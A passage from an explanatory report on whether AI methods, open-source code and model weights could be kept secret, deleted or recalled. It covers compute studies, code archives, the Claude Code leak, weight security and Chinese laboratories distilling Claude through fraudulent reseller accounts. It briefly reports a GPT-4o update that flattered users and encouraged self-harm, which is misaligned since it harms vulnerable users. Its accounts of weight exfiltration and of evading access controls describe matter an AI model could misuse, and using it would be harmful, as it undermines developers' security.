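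On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement that did not mention a pause. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Researchers at the two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests another well-equipped laboratory could find them too.

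Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, objects to part of this approach. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports careful disclosure of any discovery that threatens systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond. It opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the argument approvingly in their statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has nevertheless said that the government is right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and who sees it.

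The security expert Christopher Soghoian was blunter, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects foreign companies to do any research that Americans are not allowed to do. There is some historical support for his view, since the US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and ultimately failed. Secrecy also has drawbacks for the people who do the work. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own results classified and lose the right to read them.

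Still, a secret does not have to last forever to be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, and secrecy would protect them until they finish. Keeping the secret that long may be difficult. One source told Reuters that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that lag applied to these findings, others could have them by early March 2027 at the latest. A general lag between models is a poor guide to any particular discovery, which a rival might make sooner or miss. But nothing in the dispute suggests that the companies could keep such a secret for decades.

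### What it takes to find an idea

A developer who lacks a secret method can try to work it out, which takes people and experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute such experiments have needed. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, that were used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the capacity of the hardware. Some papers gave too little detail for one figure or the other.

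Training the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 25,000 times less than the main training run of Olmo 3. Vaswani and colleagues trained all their models on one machine with eight chips of the time, which together had less than a tenth of the computing capacity of one H100.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have remained possible under a cap. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. Scher noted that about half would also have fitted on eight H100s, the number in one standard server. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and a short test could check them. Some of these still required many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among many processors, used hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s.

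Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival states. But excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the number of operations used to develop them grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips do not account for the growth. If the trend continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and a thousand H100s, and a cap at that level might slow research.

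The main weakness of these figures is that they leave out failed experiments. If a team had first tried twenty other ideas, each using as much compute as the successful one, the search would have taken 21 times the published figure, and a cap on total operations might have prevented it. A cap on hardware would have mattered less, because a team can run its experiments one after another on the same eight chips, though this would take far longer. But researchers short of compute would probably run smaller tests and abandon weak ideas sooner. Barnett therefore treats his totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed.

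He also counts only the paper that introduced each idea. Confirming later that the idea works in large models can cost much more. The list leaves out post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which often work at the largest scales. The sample therefore covers known ideas from open models, and is weaker evidence of how hard it would be to recover the methods that laboratories now withhold.

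### Known, but of little use without chips

Barnett's count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each idea was worth. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. (Another researcher, Whitfill, argues that this may be about ten times too high.)

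The team built small transformers, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the tested improvements, including the move to the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding rough published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their weights for each token brought the total to about 76. Small-scale tests therefore explained less than a 100-fold gain, out of a total gain of 22,000-fold.

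Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. Before the transformer, the leading design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to a typical 2023 compute budget, about 10²² FLOP, gave an advantage of 352 times. Correcting Kaplan's scaling rule also mattered more at large scale and contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6.

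These factors multiply to roughly 3,360. The team compared them on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up. On that scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain the team reconstructed. They would account for about 72 percent of the full estimate of 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the largest version of Olmo 3 has about 1,100 times as many. Researchers have also spent years tuning large transformers and very little time tuning large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But when the team varied the difference between the two curves by 25 percent, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the reconstructed gain.

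If this is right, a developer can fully understand an idea and still gain little from it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress in algorithms might amount to only about a twentyfold gain. That is less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law, the steady doubling in what chips can do, would bring. A group with the complete literature and a few old computers would have the same ideas as a frontier laboratory but get only a small fraction of the benefit.

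The team accordingly suggests that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. This seems to contradict Barnett, but the two studies measure different things, and the transformer shows how both can be right. It took little compute to discover, yet became far more valuable once companies could train it on thousands of chips. The dispute is about whether researchers could recognise the next such idea in a small experiment. They could with the transformer, which by one estimate was already 20 to 50 times more efficient than its predecessor at about the scale of the original paper. The scaling rules were harder to judge, because Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules give similar results at the sizes that Kaplan's team tested, and only larger runs show which is better.

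## Could the open-source code be erased?

Developers seldom program the transformer from the paper, because they can download working versions for free. Most of the software for training and running AI models is open source, which means anyone may read, copy and change its source code, the text that programmers write. A government that wanted to stop AI development might therefore try to have this code deleted. Its chances of success would depend on how many copies exist and who holds them. A surviving copy would be useful only if it still worked with the chips and other software then in use.

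### What the code layer contains

A training run relies on several layers of software. The developer's own code describes the model and the training schedule. It calls a framework, usually PyTorch, which provides ready-made operations such as matrix multiplication and calculates how to adjust each weight. A compiler translates these operations into instructions for a particular chip, and a driver lets the operating system control that chip. Once the model is finished, a serving library replaces the training software and handles many users' requests at once.

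| Part | Examples | Is the source code public? |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | PyTorch, JAX | Yes |
| Training libraries | OLMo-core, Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | Yes |
| Serving libraries | vLLM, SGLang | Yes |
| Compilers | Triton, Nvidia's CUDA compiler | Triton yes, Nvidia's mostly no |
| Mathematical libraries for Nvidia chips | cuBLAS, cuDNN | Mostly no |
| Chip drivers | Nvidia's Linux driver | One part, since 2022 |
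| Frontier companies' in-house code | Training and serving systems | Mostly no |

The code closest to Nvidia's chips is the least open. Triton is an open-source compiler, but it relies on a closed Nvidia program for the last step, producing the chip's machine instructions. Nvidia lets anyone download the closed parts in compiled form, without the source code. Working copies are therefore common, but an outsider would struggle to adapt them to a new chip. AMD, a rival chip designer, publishes most of the source code for its equivalent software, ROCm.

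### How the copies multiply

Most programmers manage source code with Git, a program that records every change to a project. The files and their history form a repository. Programmers usually download a repository by cloning it, which copies the whole history by default, so a complete clone can replace the original. Many companies also keep private copies on their own servers so that a failure elsewhere does not interrupt their work, but nobody has counted these copies.

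Programmers also install packages from registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python, which most AI research uses. A package can contain all of a project's source code, as *10 quick tips for making your software outlive your job* (2025) points out. In China, Tsinghua University and Alibaba run public mirrors of PyPI, which spare users a slow connection to servers abroad. A mirror is a weaker safeguard than an archive because a mirror that follows its source closely may also copy deletions.

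A clone leaves out a project's "issues" and "discussions", where programmers report faults and argue about changes. GitHub, the largest host of source code, keeps these in its own database. Users can download them, but *10 quick tips* warns that anyone doing so at short notice would probably be competing with many others. The program would run without them, but its later maintainers would have lost much of the written explanation of why the code is the way it is.

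The weak point for open-source code is GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In Software Heritage's *Roberto Di Cosmo on software sovereignty* (2026), Di Cosmo, who directs that archive of source code, estimates that GitHub hosts about three-quarters of the world's public software. He warns that companies, governments and researchers everywhere would be in trouble if Microsoft cut off access for political reasons. He has an interest in saying so, since his archive offers a remedy, but a much smaller removal has already caused disruption. In March 2016 a programmer withdrew an 11-line package called left-pad from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Developers around the world could not build their programs, even though plenty of copies existed, because their tools fetched left-pad from npm each time. The registry restored it about two hours later.

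Forks on GitHub also give less protection than one might expect. A fork is a user's own copy of someone else's repository, and a popular project can have thousands. But GitHub links forks to their parent, and its *A Better DMCA Process* explains that disabling one repository automatically disables all those linked to it unless staff separate them. This doesn't affect clones that people have downloaded to their own computers.

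Small projects often disappear without anyone ordering their removal. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) found that one in seven repositories in one of its GitHub samples had been deleted or made private. Such projects may have no other copy, unlike PyTorch, which has many users.

### Archives meant to outlast GitHub

Inria, the French national institute for computing research, launched Software Heritage in 2016 in collaboration with UNESCO to preserve all publicly available source code. In March 2026 Software Heritage (2026) reported holding 28 billion source files, and by May it held close to 30 billion, from more than 5,000 hosting platforms, according to *Art in Humanity's Code* (2026). A later study, *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026), counts more than 443 million repositories. The archive takes up a little over two petabytes, which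 would fit on about 115 hard drives of 20 terabytes each.

Zacchiroli (2026), in *Software Heritage*, describes how the archive he co-founded collects its material. A program called a lister records which projects a site such as GitHub or PyPI hosts. A loader then fetches each project, and the archive stores only what it does not already have. It recognises duplicates with a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Identical files give the same string, and changing a single comma gives a different one. If ten thousand projects include the same licence text, the archive stores it only once.

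Folders and versions get identifiers in the same way. A folder's identifier depends on those of the files inside it, and a version's identifier depends on its folder and the previous version. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle graph. If someone altered an old file, its identifier would change, and so would those of every folder and later version that included it. Anyone who knows the original identifier can therefore check whether a copy is genuine, even if it comes from a stranger. The identifiers became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670, in 2025.

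When the hosting sites Gitorious and Google Code closed, the Software Heritage archive saved full copies of their repositories, according to *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026). But the archive is incomplete. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) cites an earlier study of code links in research papers, which found that Software Heritage had captured 68 percent of the links, while general web archives had at least one version of 81 percent.

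Software Heritage also encourages institutions in other countries to run mirrors with different storage technology, so that one fault or attack can't destroy every copy. The network is still small. In January 2026, Software Heritage (2026) reported that a mirror in Greece had opened and one in Germany was nearly ready. It announced another in Spain soon afterwards. AI companies and researchers also hold copies of much of this code as training data. *The Energy-Throughput Trade-off in Lossless-Compressed Source Code Storage* (2026) mentions one such collection, The Stack.

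On 2 February 2020, GitHub took a snapshot of its active public repositories, and its partner Piql wrote the 21 terabytes to 186 reels of photographic film. In July 2020 the reels went into a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* describes a chamber 250 metres deep in permafrost and film designed to last 1,000 years. Most of the data is compressed and stored as QR codes, and every reel includes a guide that people can read without a computer.

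The vault holds the latest version of each project's main branch, without its history. For projects with fewer than 250 stars (users' bookmarks), GitHub also left out compiled programs and other binary files larger than 100 kilobytes. For AI, the snapshot's date is a more serious limit. It predates GPT-3 by a few months and the H100 by two years. It was also taken before Microsoft announced DeepSpeed, the library that made the ZeRO memory-saving method widely available, later that month. Someone who recovered the reels would find an early PyTorch and several transformer programs, but hardly any of the software that developers now use to train and serve large models.

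The Svalbard reels are one part of a wider programme. GitHub reported that by mid-2020 the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, had saved about 55 terabytes of GitHub data, and that Microsoft's Project Silica had written 6,000 popular repositories into quartz glass.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, a program through which its models write and run software on a user's computer, and within hours it tried to remove the code from the internet. The company had included a debugging file of about 60 megabytes in a routine update. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Trend Micro, a security company, traced the error to a missing rule in the list of files to leave out of the update.

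Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak covered around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files and did not include model weights. The code was for the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. Users copied the code across GitHub within hours.

Anthropic withdrew the update and complained to GitHub under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that encourages websites to remove material quickly when a copyright holder objects. GitHub normally requires the complainant to name each fork. It makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories if the complainant says that most of them infringe in the same way, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub applied this exception here. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. Many were unrelated to the leak and had been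 forked from a public Claude Code repository that Anthropic had published. One developer's fork contained only skills, examples and documentation.

Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its takedown request to one repository and 96 forks, according to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. An Anthropic engineer said the company had not meant to hit legitimate forks. The 8,100 figure is the number of repositories that GitHub disabled. Jenkins and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* mistakenly treat it as a count of notices, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* treats it as a count of copies.

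Such broad removals are fairly common. Jenkins cites GitHub's figures for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 each. One of these notices, listed under Anthropic's name in a log published by GitHub (2025), affected 438 repositories. It dates from March 2025, the month after an earlier version of Claude Code exposed its source code in a similar way.

Meanwhile a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of the program overnight in Python, a different language from the original. Jin published the result as Claw-Code, which quickly gained 100,000 bookmarks and was still online a month later. No court has decided whether it infringes Anthropic's copyright. Jenkins thinks it is probably a derivative work, which would favour Anthropic, but also doubts how far copyright protects the original. Claude reportedly wrote about 90 percent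 of Claude Code, and American copyright law does not protect work created entirely by a machine.

The takedown made direct copies harder to find, according to PiunikaWeb, which also reported suspicious packages aimed at developers trying to compile the leaked code. But the takedown could not erase knowledge of the design. Six months later, *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, described how Claude Code passes work to helper agents, including the name of an individual setting.

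heise online concludes that the era of protecting software merely by keeping its source code secret is probably over. That goes too far. Every user of Claude Code already had a compiled version on their own computer, and outsiders had partly worked out how it functioned before the leak. A company's training software can stay on its own servers, where a packaging mistake is less likely to expose it.

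A government trying to erase PyTorch would have a harder task than Anthropic did. Anthropic acted within hours and could at least claim copyright. PyTorch's licence allows anyone to copy it, and people have been doing so since 2017. The government would need a new legal basis for removing it and would have to find nearly ten years' worth of copies.

### Code that survives but no longer runs

A stored program can stop working even though its file hasn't changed, because the software around it changes. Most programs use libraries written by other people, known as dependencies. A new version of a library may rename a command or drop a feature, and programs that relied on it then fail. Programmers often call this software decay.

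AI research code quickly stops working properly as the software it depends on changes. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (Jin, Wang and Nie, 2026) tested 12,106 notebooks, which are short documents that combine code with its results. The notebooks came from competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning website, and dated from 2016 to 2025. All had once run successfully, but only 26 percent achieved their original score when run again with current software. One failed because it labelled its seven categories from 1 to 7, while a newer version of the XGBoost library required labels that started at 0.

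Fewer notebooks reproduced their scores with older software. When Jin and colleagues installed the library versions that were current when each notebook was submitted, only 12 percent did so. The original set-up might still have worked. Kaggle had packaged it as a container, a file that holds a program's libraries and settings together, but no longer offered containers more than two years old. The team had to approximate them, and some of the old versions conflicted or would not install.

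Competition entries are often written hastily and not meant to be maintained, so they are a poor guide to well-engineered software. In *TimeMachine-bench*, Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026) studied public Python projects that came with their own tests. They recreated each project's original environment by hiding every package released on PyPI after a given date, and kept the projects whose tests passed. When they reran the tests with the package versions available in July 2025, at least one test failed in 36.8 percent of the projects.

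One of the researchers, who had more than eight years' experience of Python, fixed 100 of the broken projects by hand. Half of them needed changes to two lines or fewer. In one, the data library pandas had removed a command for adding rows to a table, so the researcher switched to its replacement. The researcher fixed 64 projects in under 15 minutes each, another 30 within an hour, and the remaining six within two hours. But the team had examined 196 projects to find these 100 and excluded any that took longer than two hours, so the hardest cases are missing. The researcher could also use tests to check whether each repair had worked, and many research programs have none.

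AI models can do some of this work too. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to repair the failed notebooks and got 40 percent of them to reproduce their scores, at an average cost of $0.65 each. In a sample they checked by hand, 71.5 percent of the repaired notebooks still did the same thing as the originals.

Larger research programs can take much more effort. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) tried to run and evaluate 39 machine-learning projects exactly as their developers had left them. It succeeded with 13, and with 24 after limited repairs. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) looked at the programs and data behind papers from a leading software conference. Of those its evaluators managed to run, 27.5 percent needed a lot of work. Some others remained broken despite a serious effort to fix them.

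None of these studies covers the kind of decay that is hardest to fix, which comes from changes in hardware. A container can preserve a program's libraries, but it still uses the driver of the machine it runs on, and that driver has to support the chip. Chip makers eventually stop supporting old models. In 2025, Nvidia ended support for its 2017 generation of data-centre chips in version 13 of CUDA, its programming software. Owners of those chips can keep using older versions. Running old software on new chips is harder, because software written before a chip existed may not be able to use it properly, or at all. Someone then has to write new code, and only Nvidia has the source for the closed layers.

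Software decays mainly because the hardware and other software it depends on keep changing, so a halt in AI development might slow the decay. If nobody released new libraries or chips, a working system would go on working until its hardware failed. An archivist who wanted to preserve the ability to train models would therefore do best to store complete systems, with their chips, drivers and compiled libraries, and leave them unchanged. Source code alone is more flexible, but people with the right skills would have to adapt it.

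### What a deletion order could achieve

If the United States ordered GitHub, PyPI and the developers of PyTorch to remove AI training software, they would presumably comply, since they are all based there. The main copies and the forks on GitHub would disappear within hours. Companies whose systems download the software afresh for each build would see their builds fail at once, as left-pad's users did. Large firms would probably delete their own copies too, because keeping them would be a legal risk. New users would have to look for the software in less familiar places and check that nobody had tampered with it, though the check would be easy for anyone who had noted an identifier from Software Heritage.

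The order would not reach clones on private disks or on servers in uncooperative countries. Even if every country agreed to it, inspectors could not confirm that the last copy was gone, because the code takes up so little space. One of the training frameworks that Hugging Face lists has 9,000 lines, which would fill about 180 printed pages, though it depends on PyTorch, which is much longer. Supporters of the encryption program PGP used printed code in 1997, when American export rules covered encryption software but not books. They printed the program's source code, legally took the pages abroad and scanned them to rebuild it. Users also copy and re-upload published model weights, although these files are much larger.

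Ending maintenance would probably do more lasting damage than deleting files. PyTorch keeps working with new chips because a large group of programmers, many employed by technology companies, continually update it. An order could stop most of them, since they work in public under their own names. After ten years without maintenance, anyone with an old clone could still read the code and run it on old machines. To run it on newer chips, they would first have to make a decade's worth of missed updates, with the chip maker's help on the closed parts. The repair studies suggest that updating a small program might take hours, but nobody has measured how much work a whole software stack would need after ten years.

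A deletion order is most likely to work on code that was never open source. A frontier company's in-house training system may exist only on servers the company controls. Inspectors could supervise its removal, though they might miss a stolen or hidden copy. The engineers who wrote it would also remember how it was organised and could start rebuilding it from open libraries.

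## Can model weights be recalled once they exist?

Engineers can rewrite much of their lost code from memory, but a model's weights can include a trillion numbers, too many for anyone to memorise. If every copy of a weights file disappeared, the developer would have to train the model again. Even if the developer repeated the training faithfully, small random differences would produce different weights. Deleting every copy could therefore destroy something valuable, but the chances of doing so depend mainly on whether the developer ever published the weights.

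### What a copy costs

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second can move it in a little over 13 minutes. Cloud companies typically charge less than ten cents a gigabyte for outgoing data, so the transfer would cost under $100.

The cost of training depends on the model's design. If the developer uses 20 tokens per weight, the ratio engineers usually take from the Chinchilla rule, training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the efficiency Olmo 3 reached on its H100s, and at $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $165 million. Many recent models of this size use only a small part of the network for each token, which makes training much cheaper. If that part had 32 billion weights, training would cost about $5 million by the same calculation, though the file would be just as large.

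DeepSeek gave a similar figure, $5.6 million, for its V3 model, which has 671 billion weights. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), American security agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that they accuse DeepSeek of extracting from American models. DeepSeek also stated that the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments. But even $5.6 million is tens of thousands of times the price of copying the weights.

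### Three models that Microsoft withdrew

A developer that publishes weights can take down its own copy, as Microsoft has done several times. In April 2024 its researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

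The team's older models disappeared at about the same time. In *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, GitHub user ethanc8 (2024) linked to replacements and asked anyone with other copies to upload them, but had not checked that the replacements matched the originals.

In August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, which can turn a script into 90 minutes of speech with up to four voices. Eleven days later it removed the code for this from GitHub because, according to the project's page, *VibeVoice* (2025), people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. The page still links to a version with 1.5 billion weights, but Microsoft withdrew a larger one.

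Users soon reassembled the project. A community copy, also called *VibeVoice*, preserved the deleted code and added unofficial tools for further training. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* combines that code with a mirror of the weights. The larger model became easier to use after its withdrawal because Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* adapted it to a widely used Hugging Face library.

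Around the end of July 2026, Microsoft removed Mage-Flow, a family of image generators with 4 billion weights, from Hugging Face. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reported that versions converted to other file formats were still available. One set is in Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*, which repackages the model for a popular image-making program. Another user, M-vdBerg, uploaded an unmodified copy in *Mage-Flow*, with checksums for verifying downloads. M-vdBerg left the identifier of Microsoft's original version blank, so anyone downloading the copy has to trust that it matches the original.

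None of these cases tested how much a determined owner could remove. Microsoft had released VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to redistribute them. M-vdBerg offers to delete the mirror if a rights holder asks. Many of the copies are on Hugging Face, so that one company could take them down. A volunteer account there called "backups" stores copies of open models, including a DeepSeek model with 685 billion weights. Its profile includes a request that Hugging Face not delete it.

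A public deadline for removing models gives users more time to copy them. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised to archive the models and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A court could order Hugging Face to remove these, but the company couldn't delete the copies on people's own disks.

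### Getting a model out of use

A government may care more about stopping companies from using a model than about deleting every copy. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House of Representatives committees published a report on Chinese open models in American companies. They warned of a repeat of what happened with the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

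Models are harder to trace than radio equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies use. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original. The same article cites the committee chairs' figure that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year.

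The chairs estimate that replacing a model can take months of work. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports a warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, but the report's foreword uses that description for earlier hardware such as Huawei's. DoorDash, a food delivery company, told the committees it had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

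A well-run company that knows which models it has can manage that delay. But firms that bought a product with a renamed model inside might not know they had anything to replace. The chairs therefore recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product, and a common standard for recording where models come from. Such records would help enforce a ban on use, but they would do little about weights that a company keeps on a disk after it stops using them.

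### How far behind are the open models?

The permanence of open models matters more because they appear to be months, not years, behind closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 6 to 12 months. The gap between Chinese and American models also indicates the size of the lag, because the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones are closed. In congressional testimony, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023.

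On some measures the gap is smaller. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) discusses results from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In early December 2025 the best Chinese open models scored so close to the top closed ones that the site ranked them all joint first. But Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such rankings. Voters may also struggle to tell two strong models apart on everyday questions, even if one is much better at difficult work.

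The House chairs argue that the six-month lag no longer holds in cybersecurity. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete software exploits without human help. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is not much shorter than six or seven, and Anthropic had presumably had its model for some time before announcing it. Still, a capability that Anthropic had tried to keep from the public was now available in a file that nobody could recall.

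So the gap is probably around half a year, and smaller for some tasks. Keeping a model closed delays wide access to its abilities by months if other developers continue to publish strong weights, but they may stop. The chairs report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such a restriction could keep the next model from foreign users, but it would have no practical effect on copies of earlier models already abroad.

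### Guarding closed weights

Users of a closed model send it text and receive text back, while the weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud provider. Thousands of copies may exist, because every group of chips that runs the model loads one, but a small number of organisations know where the copies are and can delete them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that was downloaded more than three million times a month and that the company could not have recalled.

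A developer that wanted to delete a closed model for good would also have to find its backups, the copies saved during training and any smaller models trained on its answers. Destroying the encryption keys would make any encrypted copies useless. Inspectors could watch all this but, as with code, might miss a hidden copy.

A single leaked copy of the weights is enough to make a closed model open in practice. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

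Stealing weights from a well-protected company is harder. A thief must first reach a computer that can read the unencrypted file, either by breaking in or through someone who already has access. The thief must then move a very large file out without setting off an alarm. Using the model also requires software that fits its design and enough chips to run it. Employees are a risk. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

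*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. It concluded that protecting them from the most capable states would require much more investment over the following years. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for its strongest model, designed mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. The company required a second person to approve some kinds of access and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights.

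That limit makes a large file slow to steal. If no more than 10 million bits a second could leave, the terabyte that takes 13 minutes on a fast connection would take more than nine days, and security staff would have that long to notice. A thief who carried out a drive would avoid the limit, so the company also has to control physical access. These measures can plausibly keep weights safe from most criminals for years. They are much less certain to work for decades against a large intelligence agency, which needs to succeed only once.

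### Learning from a model's answers

Competitors can obtain some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Most forbid competitors to do it, but a company that sells its model's answers to the public also gives competitors answers they could use as training data.

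In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three differed greatly in scale:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of software tools |
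| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, operating a computer, image analysis |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The laboratories got around this by using resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another. Anthropic attributed the traffic to the laboratories using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Some of Moonshot's account data matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

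The laboratories sought more than finished answers from Claude. DeepSeek asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a given answer, producing training examples for a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model then learns partly from its own attempts and need not copy Claude's answers.

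In April 2026 the White House made similar accusations in a memo, which the Chinese embassy dismissed as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. In September the National Security Agency and two other American agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three laboratories that Anthropic had accused, and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that the agencies inferred this and presented no direct evidence that the state had directed anyone. The agencies also link DeepSeek's campaign to the training of V3 and R1, but many of the American models they list, such as GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek had first released both, so those models could have contributed only to later versions.

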